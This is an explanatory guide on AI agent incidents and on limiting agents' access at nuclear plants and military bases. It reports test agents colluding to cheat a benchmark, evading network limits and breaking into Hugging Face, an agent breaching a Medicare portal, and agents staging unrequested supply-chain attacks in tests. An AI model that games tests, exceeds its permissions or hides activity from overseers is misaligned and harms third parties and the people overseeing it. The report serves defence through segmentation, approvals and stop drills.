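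### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and the agents looked for ways to cheat on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

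The behaviour had started two months earlier. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of an internal OpenAI software server |
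| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the server; agents regain internet access the same day |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days of those first commands. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the commands and 54 days after the first forbidden internet access. An OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. According to *Now we have a timeline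 of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and review more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI (2026) had earlier stated that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

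Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That probably limited the damage, since an attacker with the same access who wanted to delete data could have done far more.

The agents also caused an outage in OpenAI's own IT on 4 July through the sheer volume of their activity. A site can therefore lose a service even if no agent gives a destructive command. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI later locked away the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs.

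Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents kept going partly because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject the answers they already had. Their attack on Hugging Face did not improve their test results.

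### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's disclosures

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

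According to OpenAI, the direct damage was slight. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

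The government's own systems missed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs, but the company waited until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, to tell the agency that runs Medicare. The warning went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard four days later.

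OpenAI had good reasons to help, but took about four weeks to pass on what it knew. A site that wants such warnings promptly needs a contact address that outsiders can find and that its security staff monitor on nights and weekends.

The Medicare agent also had a more ordinary job than the Hugging Face agents, since nobody was testing its hacking skills. Both cases began when an agent could not get what it needed by permitted means, and Lemkin traces the Replit deletion to database queries that unexpectedly came back empty. It is therefore worth having a separate alert for when an agent gets stuck on a task, even if it has not yet broken any rule.

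Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have exceeded their limits. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

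### What the UK institute's tests measure

Incidents show that agents can exceed their limits but give little idea of how often they do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has counted unsanctioned actions in controlled runs. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 such actions, all in 10 of the runs (about 8%).

The institute also looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through something it relies on, as the compromised LiteLLM package did. In a fully simulated test, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, although nobody had asked the agents for one and the targets were outside their assigned task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

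This is surprising, because Astra kept within its limits far more often than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Astra may be more skilled at attacks. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so a model that attempts few but completes most of them can score higher than a less skilled model that attempts many. The tests also differed, and a model that shows restraint in a simulated office may not do so in a simulated network full of weaknesses.

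Like the results of OpenAI's own tests, these percentages don't measure how likely an agent at a plant is to do the same. Astra was a pre-release version, and OpenAI's usual filters against dangerous cyber activity were off. Testers turn such safeguards off to see what the model does without them. A customer's agent would normally have these filters, the product's standing instructions and some form of monitoring.

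After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If the same factor applied to Astra's 29.2%, the rate would drop below 0.3%, or about one run in 340. But there is no good reason to expect the same factor in a different test, and OpenAI was measuring its own product.

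Test scenarios also contain something to attack, whereas an agent that prepares work orders at a plant may go weeks without such an opportunity, so its rate per task should be lower still. But the figures measured with safeguards off remain relevant to a site that builds its own agent around a bare model. Such a site does not automatically get ChatGPT's software and instructions, and it may discover too late which safeguards it left out.

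### A warning about agents or negligence by their owners

Experts disagree about what the Hugging Face incident shows. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called it "a major warning shot" on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. On this reading, the agents' behaviour is what matters. They entered another company's systems in pursuit of a narrow goal, and some continued after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent waited until another posted a "GO" message, which it then treated as permission.

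Others blame the people who ran the test. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (*Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*) that the "agents did exactly what they were trained to do". He called the security of the test environment extremely lax and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, also sees negligence in the incident and no sign of a super-capable AI going rogue.

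OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also believes the unauthorised messaging arose from training in which agents were supposed to work together, which is close to Misra's point. In its defence, OpenAI says it had tested the isolated environment beforehand.

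The outside investigation cannot settle the question of negligence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how well those safeguards worked.

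Negligence explains why the agents got out and why nobody stopped them for so long, but it is a weaker explanation of why they tried. An ordinary program in the same badly guarded environment would not have searched another company's servers for a way to cheat. Misra may be right that training produced this behaviour, but a plant that buys an agent gets the results of that training and can't redo it. Some agents on the message board refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable, but a site can't know in advance which kind of agent it will get.

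Operators should not take comfort from the negligence reading either. If a leading AI company can overlook warnings for weeks while specifically testing dangerous capabilities, a base with a small IT staff could do the same. The advice is much the same on both readings. The site should assume that an agent may try to exceed its task, and rely on limits that still hold if it does.

### The absence of cases at nuclear plants and bases

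No public source confirms that a deployed AI agent has damaged the IT systems of a nuclear plant or a military base. Outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations in November 2026 led to speculation that AI was involved, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies found ordinary technical causes and no evidence of malicious AI activity.

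The absence of recorded cases is partly good news, but it mostly reflects how few agents such sites have run. It is also weak evidence that nothing has happened. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and told it. A military base may classify an incident, and a plant may accurately log one as a routine IT fault, such as a "misconfigured role", even when an agent did the deleting.

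## Whether damage can pass from office networks to physical equipment

Damage that an AI agent does to a plant's office network can reach physical equipment in five main ways: through network connections to operational technology (OT), through accounts and remote access that work on both sides, through USB drives and vendor updates, through false records that people act on, and through the loss of IT services that operations need. Nuclear plants have strong technical barriers against the first three. False records are harder to stop because staff are supposed to follow work orders. An agent confined to business systems is therefore more likely to cause physical harm through a false record than by taking over a controller.

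### Network connections into OT

Any connection that brings OT readings to the office is a possible way into the OT network. A data diode blocks an agent in the office from using this route, as long as nobody has installed another connection that bypasses it.

A small change to an office computer has already shut down a US reactor. In March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the Hatch nuclear plant's business network in Georgia. According to the Washington Post, that computer exchanged data with one of the plant's control systems, and restarting it reset the data there. The safety systems registered the missing readings as a loss of cooling water and shut the reactor down for 48 hours. There was no attack, and the safety systems worked as designed. A data diode, which lets data flow only one way, would have blocked the reset. Where a two-way connection remains,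 an agent that patches office computers could repeat the engineer's mistake.

Attackers' AI has also searched for connections between office networks and physical equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the OT security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly malicious scripts that the models wrote.

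By January the attacker was inside the utility's office network and had told Claude to gather information there. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and OT networks. Nobody had told it about industrial systems, but it recognised what the server was for and picked it as a valuable target. It read the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the login page. They all failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT network.

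The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology (OT). Dragos concludes that current AI models bring no new techniques against industrial equipment, but make it more visible to intruders already in the office network. The company also argues that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough without monitoring of the OT network, though it sells such monitoring. Its account of the intrusion is still worrying, because a single password protected a platform that could control equipment. A nuclear plant with a one-way link has a much better barrier at that point, but the water or heating plant of a military base may not.

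### Shared accounts and remote access

If an OT server accepts the same accounts as the office, an intruder can log in with a stolen office password, and the firewall will let them through as an ordinary user. The usual barriers are separate accounts for OT, a second proof of identity for anyone who logs in from outside, and remote connections that staff switch on only for a particular job.

A July 2026 campaign against Taiwan's government suggests how far AI agents can get when accounts are poorly secured. The Israeli security company Dream found nearly 1,400 files from the operation in an online archive. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, took over more than 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents used no undisclosed software flaws, but some passwords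 were predictable from employee numbers, and one login could open other systems without a further check.

Reports disagree about what happened at Taiwan's nuclear safety agency. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" the agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream's own post, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, says only that the agents were scanning these organizations for weaknesses. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) also describes a scan. Scanning is a search for a way in, so it doesn't show that the attacker found one. The agency is a regulator, so even a successful break-in there would not have reached a reactor's controls.

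Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that the attackers combined conventional hacking with AI agents and said the affected agencies had completed their response, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The more detailed claims are less well supported. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that only Dream has published a technical analysis, and Blanchard and Satter report that the company declined to share its data with Reuters. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told them that somebody still had to choose the targets and set the objective.

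### Controllers exposed to the internet

Attackers can reach some controllers without going through the office network. In August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, warned about attacks on the Siemens S7 series of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers at level 1 of the Purdue model. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), reports that attackers use AI to write scripts that pose as monitoring tools and can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The attackers look for controllers that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks, and get in where the owner has left the default login or set up only minimal protection.

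The agencies judge that the attackers are exploring and preparing for later disruption. They report read and write operations on controllers but no physical damage, and they do not name the attackers or any victims. The threat is still serious because the targeted models include safety controllers, and a script that can write to a controller may be able to stop the equipment that the controller runs. AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed for such scripts, according to the advisory.

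The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing. Nuclear plants, which the US government treats as a separate sector, are not on the list. Attackers can't reach a nuclear plant's controllers this way if the plant keeps them behind a data diode or an air gap, but the agencies warn that owners may not realise a contractor's remote access has exposed their equipment. Suspending the site's IT would not help against these attacks, because they don't depend on the office network. The site would have to find the exposed controller and disconnect it.

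### USB drives, vendor updates and Kudankulam

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment, got into isolated systems, most likely on a USB drive. The controllers it attacked were also from the Siemens S7 series.

In 2019, intruders reached the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant but not the reactor controls. The Indian broadcaster NDTV attributes this to the isolation of the control systems, and reports that the malware was designed for surveillance and data collection. The case is good evidence that attackers can get into a nuclear plant's office network, but weaker evidence that the isolation is strong, since malware built to collect information from office computers may never have tested it.

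An agent may handle files that an engineer later carries to the OT network on a USB drive. If a plant lets an agent download vendors' updates or prepare settings for a controller, a mistake or a hidden instruction in the office can reach the OT network this way. Plants can scan the drive on a separate computer, check the vendor's digital signature and try the update on a spare controller first. The signature proves only who published the file, so it would not have helped against the postmark-mcp package, whose own publisher added the malicious line. A trial on spare equipment is a better check, though it can miss a fault that appears only after weeks of use.

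Small modular reactors, which are compact reactors that companies hope to build in series, may make these barriers harder to maintain. Fuming Jiang, who directs the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Office of Safety and Security Coordination, told NDTV in 2026 that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants" and that the agency was helping countries prevent it. NDTV's report adds, in its own words rather than the IAEA's, that small reactors will be more automated and that staff may operate some of them remotely, which could give attackers more targets.

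Operating a reactor from another town requires a connection that carries commands into the OT network, so a data diode that only lets data out can't be used. Automation alone doesn't require an incoming connection. Without one, a highly automated reactor is no easier to reach from the office network than an old one, although staff may be slower to notice when something is wrong.

### Records that people act on

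A data diode cannot block a work order that a mechanic carries by hand from the office to the pump. The table gives examples of what an agent could do to a nuclear plant's records without leaving the business network.

| Record | What an agent might do | Possible physical effect | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work orders | Close the order for a new pump bearing | The old bearing runs until it fails | Vibration alarms, routine tests of the pump |
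| Maintenance history | Record an inspection that nobody carried out | A crack goes unnoticed until the next one | The technician's signed paperwork |
| Access lists | Keep a dismissed contractor on the list | Someone gets in who should not | Guards, a separate check before renewing badges |
| Licensing documents | Misstate a limit from the safety analysis | The plant makes a change on a false assumption | Review by engineers and the regulator |

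One wrong work order should rarely matter much at a nuclear plant. Essential systems have backup pumps, and staff test the pumps on a schedule and walk past them on their rounds. These safeguards work less well when the same mistake affects every pump. Suppose an agent cleaning up the maintenance database changes the greasing interval for one type of bearing from three months to thirteen. The backup pump then wears out along with the main pump, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

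The reactor protection system would still insert the control rods, but the fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. Tests would probably find the first bad bearing long before that mattered. Whether the plant then finds the others depends on how the engineer investigates. If the engineer looks up the greasing interval in the same database, the crew will appear to have greased the bearing on time.

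False records can also hide an attack. In their advice on the Siemens controllers, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list a controller change without a matching work order as a warning sign. An agent with permission to create work orders could supply the missing one, either because of a prompt injection or because its task was to clear up discrepancies between work orders and controller changes. A plant that relies on this warning sign should make sure that a person approved the order.

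Access lists have a similar weak point. US rules require nuclear plants to protect the computers that serve security functions, which would include the badge system. But a contractor's departure is usually recorded first in a personnel system on the office network. If that update doesn't reach the badge system, the contractor's badge can still open doors, even if the badge system itself hasn't been compromised.

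The case for this route rests more on reasoning than on recorded cases involving agents. The nearest precedent is again Stuxnet, which showed operators normal readings while it damaged the machines. The operators trusted their screens, and there is little reason to think people would be more suspicious of a maintenance history.

### IT services that operations need

A nuclear plant can keep its reactor running without email, but it has more trouble without the systems that plan repairs, issue work permits and track spare parts. Staff can use paper for a while, but the work slows and starts to pile up. US operating licences also set deadlines for testing safety equipment. A plant that can't carry out a test on time, or can't show that it did, may eventually have to shut the reactor down.

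Printed procedures, offline copies of important records and staff who have practised working from them can help a plant keep running when its office systems fail. An operator may still stop working equipment as a precaution, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021 after ransomware hit its IT. A nuclear plant would most likely shut down in an orderly way and stop supplying electricity, with no damage to the equipment. An agent that disabled enough of the office systems for long enough could therefore take a reactor off the grid without reaching any of its controls.

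### Weapons and command networks

Public sources don't describe how the networks that control weapons connect to a base's other systems, so they can't establish whether an agent on the office network could reach them. An officer with the right clearance would have to trace the connections, and could use the same five routes as a checklist.

More is known about the rest of a base, which has pumps, generators, fuel stores and electronic door locks like any other large site. Some of these may use the same kinds of controllers as factory equipment. The agencies note that defence contractors also use Siemens S7 controllers.

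Bad records can also do military harm. If a maintenance agent lists a unit's generators as repaired when they are still broken, a commander may send the unit out without reliable power. An attacker could cause this without getting near a weapon.

### The dispute over nuclear paperwork

Licensing documents are among the first things for which the nuclear industry and its regulators have used AI. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that this paperwork is itself safety work, even though it seems remote from the physical equipment. A licence application has to explain why a reactor is safe, and engineers may discover gaps in the explanation while they write it. On this view, engineers who use AI to produce the text quickly may skip the thinking that the text was supposed to record. Heidy Khlaaf is head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes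 the AI industry.

AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws on their report and calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting. It cites the models' high rates of false statements and their tendency to overgeneralise scientific conclusions. It argues that even tiny errors can compromise safety thresholds and lead to catastrophe. Khlaaf also objected to the Energy Department slides, which described a future where reactors run with very little human intervention. She told 404 Media, in *Atoms for Algorithms*, that the slides confirmed that using generative AI for licensing was the department's strategy, when it might have seemed limited to isolated private projects.

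The industry and regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually reply that experts review every output. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave NDTV a similar assurance about AI in inspections, promising to do nothing "without the critical eye of our experts".

A document can affect safety, as the critics say, because a plant may later rely on a wrong limit in it when changing equipment. But most small errors in a long application have no physical effect, and designers leave margins for some of those that do, so the critics' point about minute errors is too strong as a general rule.

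The reply is more convincing for some errors than for others. A reviewer can compare a pressure limit with the original calculation and see that it is wrong. If the draft leaves out a hazard altogether, the reviewer has to think of it independently. The time spent drafting also matters. In the Energy Department's experiment, AI did weeks of drafting in a day. Some of those weeks would have gone on formatting, but engineers would presumably have spent others reading the safety analysis closely. If the review takes only a few days, the plant may lose that close reading, which nobody had listed as a check.

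This makes the case for a ban stronger for drafting than for search, since an engineer who uses AI to find an old standard still reads the standard. Regulators could test the industry's reply on drafting by planting known errors in AI-written applications, including a few missing hazards, and counting how many the reviewers find.

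## Limiting an agent's access before it is deployed

A site can most easily refuse an agent a permission before deployment, when nobody depends on the agent yet. Security agencies have published two main texts, both voluntary, on how to limit AI in critical infrastructure. The December 2025 *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers AI that runs on operational technology (OT) equipment or uses its data. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026, covers agents on IT networks.

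### What the two official texts recommend

The December principles from CISA and its partners favour a design in which the OT network pushes its data out, so the AI system needs no standing inbound access (a connection into OT that stays open between tasks). Data that go on to business networks should travel one way and pass through an intermediate store that staff can audit. Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. For example, a plant might decide to withdraw a model that predicts pump failures once it has missed two of them. The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

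In their May guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should value reversibility above efficiency.

If read strictly, the May guidance rules out much of the work that sites want agents to do. A plant can make a task less risky by preventing the agent from making changes, but the plant's maintenance records are sensitive even if the agent can only read them.

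### The pressure to adopt agents faster

Four days before the May guidance came out, the US Army gathered 14 technology executives at the Pentagon for an exercise meant to speed up its use of agents in cyber defence. In the scenario, an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The Army intends to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to an Army text reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* quotes a speaker arguing that if attackers use agents, defenders will have to use the same tools at the same speed.

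An agent that defends a base's network needs to see most of it and be able to cut parts of it off, so its work is sensitive and not low-risk. Speed is still a good reason to let an agent take actions that are urgent and easy to undo, such as disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes. It is a much weaker reason to let an agent delete accounts, and hardly a reason to let it handle paperwork, because a plant loses little if paperwork takes another month.

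A 90-day pilot can also follow the agencies' advice to start with little access and add more as the agent proves reliable. During the pilot, the agent can read a copy of the network's data without being able to change anything. The danger is that a pilot is given wide permissions to impress people quickly, and then keeps them.

### Deciding whether the task needs an agent

Both texts advise organisations to consider simpler solutions first. In the May guidance, these include dropping a low-value process altogether. A plant that wants to prioritise leak repairs could add a "leaking?" box to its defect form, which needs no agent and gives an attacker very little to exploit.

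If an agent still looks worthwhile, the site should set written targets for it before the trial begins. In a fictional example from CISA and its partners, an AI system that predicts generator failures must give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and rarely raise a false alarm. Managers can then reject a tool that misses its targets, even if people like it.

### Listing what the agent must read and change

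The site then lists every system the agent needs and what it must do there: read, add, change, delete or send. The site refuses anything not on the list. The May guidance adds time limits, so an agent that compiles a weekly report has no access for the rest of the week.

People tend to examine closely what an agent can change and overlook what it can read. The site should try to deny the agent at least one part of the "lethal trifecta" (private data, material from outsiders and a way to send data out). The software must also check each user's own permissions, so that the agent does not become a "confused deputy" that uses its access to do things the user isn't allowed to do.

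Saul (2026), who leads incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud division, recommends deciding before deployment what the organisation could isolate without stopping its work. For a plant, that means listing, for each of the agent's connections, the jobs that would stop without it.

### Giving the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Each agent should have its own account, so that staff can tell its actions from everyone else's and cancel its access without affecting other accounts. The agencies recommend a register of approved agents, which staff should regularly compare with the agents actually running. The network should block any agent that isn't in the register, and no agent should be able to change its own permissions.

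Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Someone who steals a one-hour token at 10:00 has to finish by 11:00, while a stolen permanent key works until somebody notices and revokes it. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens (NIST (2026)).

The institute followed these in October with ten principles for agent identities, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a firm separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that current technology does not yet fully meet all ten. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier which principles its product meets, and question the supplier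 further if it claims to meet them all.

### Placing the agent in a separate segment

Segmentation divides a network into parts with controlled connections, so that a fault or intruder in one part does not reach the others. The agent's segment should have a single exit, a monitored gateway that allows only connections on an approved list. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommended this arrangement in October 2026, in guidance mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents. The agencies advise these companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

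The gateway should also be able to cut the agent off from its model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough in an emergency, so controls may also have to cut off its model access and restrict its network access (Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*). Without its model, the agent can't choose new actions, though other systems may still carry out those it has already requested.

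Decoys can reveal an agent that has left its segment. A decoy is a file or password that no legitimate task requires, and it raises an alarm when anything touches it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices include this method.

### Requiring human approval for consequential actions

The agencies want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. The site decides which actions these are, because an agent that makes this decision can exempt its own actions from approval.

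The safest arrangement is to not give the agent the permission. Instead, the agent submits a request, a person approves it, and a separate program carries it out. The approval screen should show the exact command and the records it affects. If it shows only the agent's summary, a reviewer may approve "tidy up duplicates" without knowing that this means deleting 5,000 reports.

Human approval of an agent's actions works only if requests are rare. At two minutes each, ten requests a day take 20 minutes, but 200 would take one person nearly seven hours, and by the afternoon that person would probably be approving everything.

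### Keeping logs out of reach and a manual substitute ready

The systems the agent uses should log its actions and send the logs somewhere the agent can't write to. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga points out that when a supplier hosts the agent, the supplier keeps the record of the agent's steps. The customer still has its own login and database logs. Good logs also let a site respond in proportion to an incident. Japan AISI, a government institute, warns that organisations that can't see how far an AI incident reaches may suspend far more systems than necessary.

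The last step is to prepare a way to do the job without the agent. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Besides forms and access to the records, a manual process therefore needs people who have recently used both. Without such a process, managers may hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent because the work would stop too.

### What the nuclear rules require

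The main US cyber security rule for nuclear power plants is 10 CFR 73.54, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2009. It requires "high assurance" that a plant's digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks. The rule covers systems that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness, along with any support system whose compromise would harm those functions. The plant must defend these systems in layers, be able to detect and recover from attacks, and evaluate changes to the systems before making them.

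The rule doesn't mention AI, but the plant would have to evaluate the change before connecting an agent to a protected system. An agent on the business network may fall outside the rule, but its location alone doesn't determine this because the rule defines its scope by what a system does.

This rule is about attacks, so a plant that follows only this rule could still overlook an agent that deletes records by mistake. The October practices have roughly the opposite gap, because they focus on actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and count the results of a prompt injection as instructed. A plant's own procedure has to cover both attacks and mistakes.

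In a 2024 joint report on AI in nuclear plants, regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada found that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component", according to FedScoop's *NRC report pushes nuclear sector on monitoring and boundaries for AI use*. This is a serious obstacle because the nuclear industry calculates risk from such probabilities. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start because many similar pumps have run for years under known conditions. An agent's mistakes, however, depend on the text it reads, which an attacker may have written, and the supplier may replace the model next month.

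The regulators advised plants to trust the equipment around the AI rather than the AI itself. Conventional systems should limit the AI's inputs and outputs, and the AI should be built from small modules so that a fault stays in one of them. Designers who follow this advice assume that the AI could give the worst possible output at any time. The permissions in the steps above limit an agent on the same assumption.

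Since 2024, testers have published many failure rates for agents, but each describes one model under one set of attacks, so these rates don't provide the kind of probability that a safety case needs. Regulators have moved more slowly than the industry, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is still working out its approach to AI. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so nuclear plant operators should check the current wording of the cyber security rule before relying on any summary of it.

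### An agent that sorts defect reports

Suppose a plant receives 40 defect reports a day and wants an agent to put the urgent ones first. An engineer now reads them all each morning. The quickest way to set up the agent would be to copy the engineer's account, which can open most documents, change reports and work orders, and send email. The table compares this broad access with a narrower alternative.

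| Permission | Narrow grant | Reason | Compromised agent, broad grant | Compromised agent, narrow grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read defect reports | Granted, except those about security | It has to compare new reports with old ones | Collects every known weakness of the plant | Collects equipment defects only |
| Read the equipment list | Granted, on a copy | Urgency depends on what the equipment does | Relabels a safety pump as unimportant | Reads the list |
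| Set priorities | May suggest one in a separate field | This is the task | Overwrites the engineer's decision | Makes a bad suggestion |
| Close or merge reports | Refused | A closed report leaves the queue | Closes hundreds in minutes | Leaves a refused attempt in the log |
| Change work orders | Refused | Sorting doesn't require it | Cancels repairs | Leaves a refused attempt in the log |
| Send email or use the internet | Refused, except the link to its model | Sorting doesn't require it | Sends the records to an outsider | Can reach only the model's server |
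| Write to logs | Refused | Investigators need them | Erases its traces | Leaves its traces intact |

The agent's narrow access still leaves two risks. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the reports leave the plant every day by design, so the plant has to trust the supplier or run the model itself. The agent can also rank a leaking pipe as minor, either by mistake or because someone hid an instruction in a report.

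Fixed rules can limit the second risk. Any report about safety equipment goes to the engineer first, whatever the agent suggests. The agent's ranking sets only the reading order of the rest, and the engineer still reads every report by the end of the day. A wrong ranking then delays a report by a few hours. The plant gives up some of the labour saving because the engineer reads as much as before, but the engineer should still see urgent reports sooner.

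The trial should count missed urgent reports, because overall accuracy is misleading. If 2% of reports are urgent, an agent that calls every report minor is right 98% of the time. A month of 1,200 reports would contain about 24 urgent ones. Catching all 24 would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that misses one urgent report in ten would still have about an 8% chance of catching them all.

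The plant can get a better estimate of the agent's miss rate by testing it on archived reports. If the agent catches all of 300 old urgent reports, its miss rate on similar reports is unlikely to be above 1%. That result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle reports written to deceive it, so the trial should include some of those too. The plant should also set a threshold for returning to manual sorting, such as one missed report about safety equipment.

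### The stand-down drill

A stand-down drill tests whether agents that are told to stop have stopped acting and lost their access. Organisations in national security or critical infrastructure should run one before giving agents any access to their systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. The article also says organisations must test agents as a team, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted together in ways that tests of single agents could have missed.

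Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill for internet providers that a plant could adapt. Suppose the plant has three connected agents, which sort reports, schedule repairs and order parts. The drill runs on a copy of the network, so the orders are harmless:

1. Staff give the agents a joint task and make sure that some of the work is waiting in a queue, such as a parts order due to go out in an hour.
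2. Halfway through, the person on duty withdraws the agents' access and starts a clock.
3. Staff try each agent's credentials against every system that used to accept them.
4. They check that no queued order goes out and that any further agents started by the three have also stopped.
5. They read the logs of the receiving systems for any action after the cut-off.
6. Meanwhile, an engineer sorts the day's reports by hand.

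Step 3 often gives an unexpected result because some tokens carry their own expiry time and signature, and the receiving system may check nothing else. In that case, the token works until it expires, even if the issuer cancels it. An agent with a one-hour token may therefore be able to keep working for up to an hour after the order to stop.
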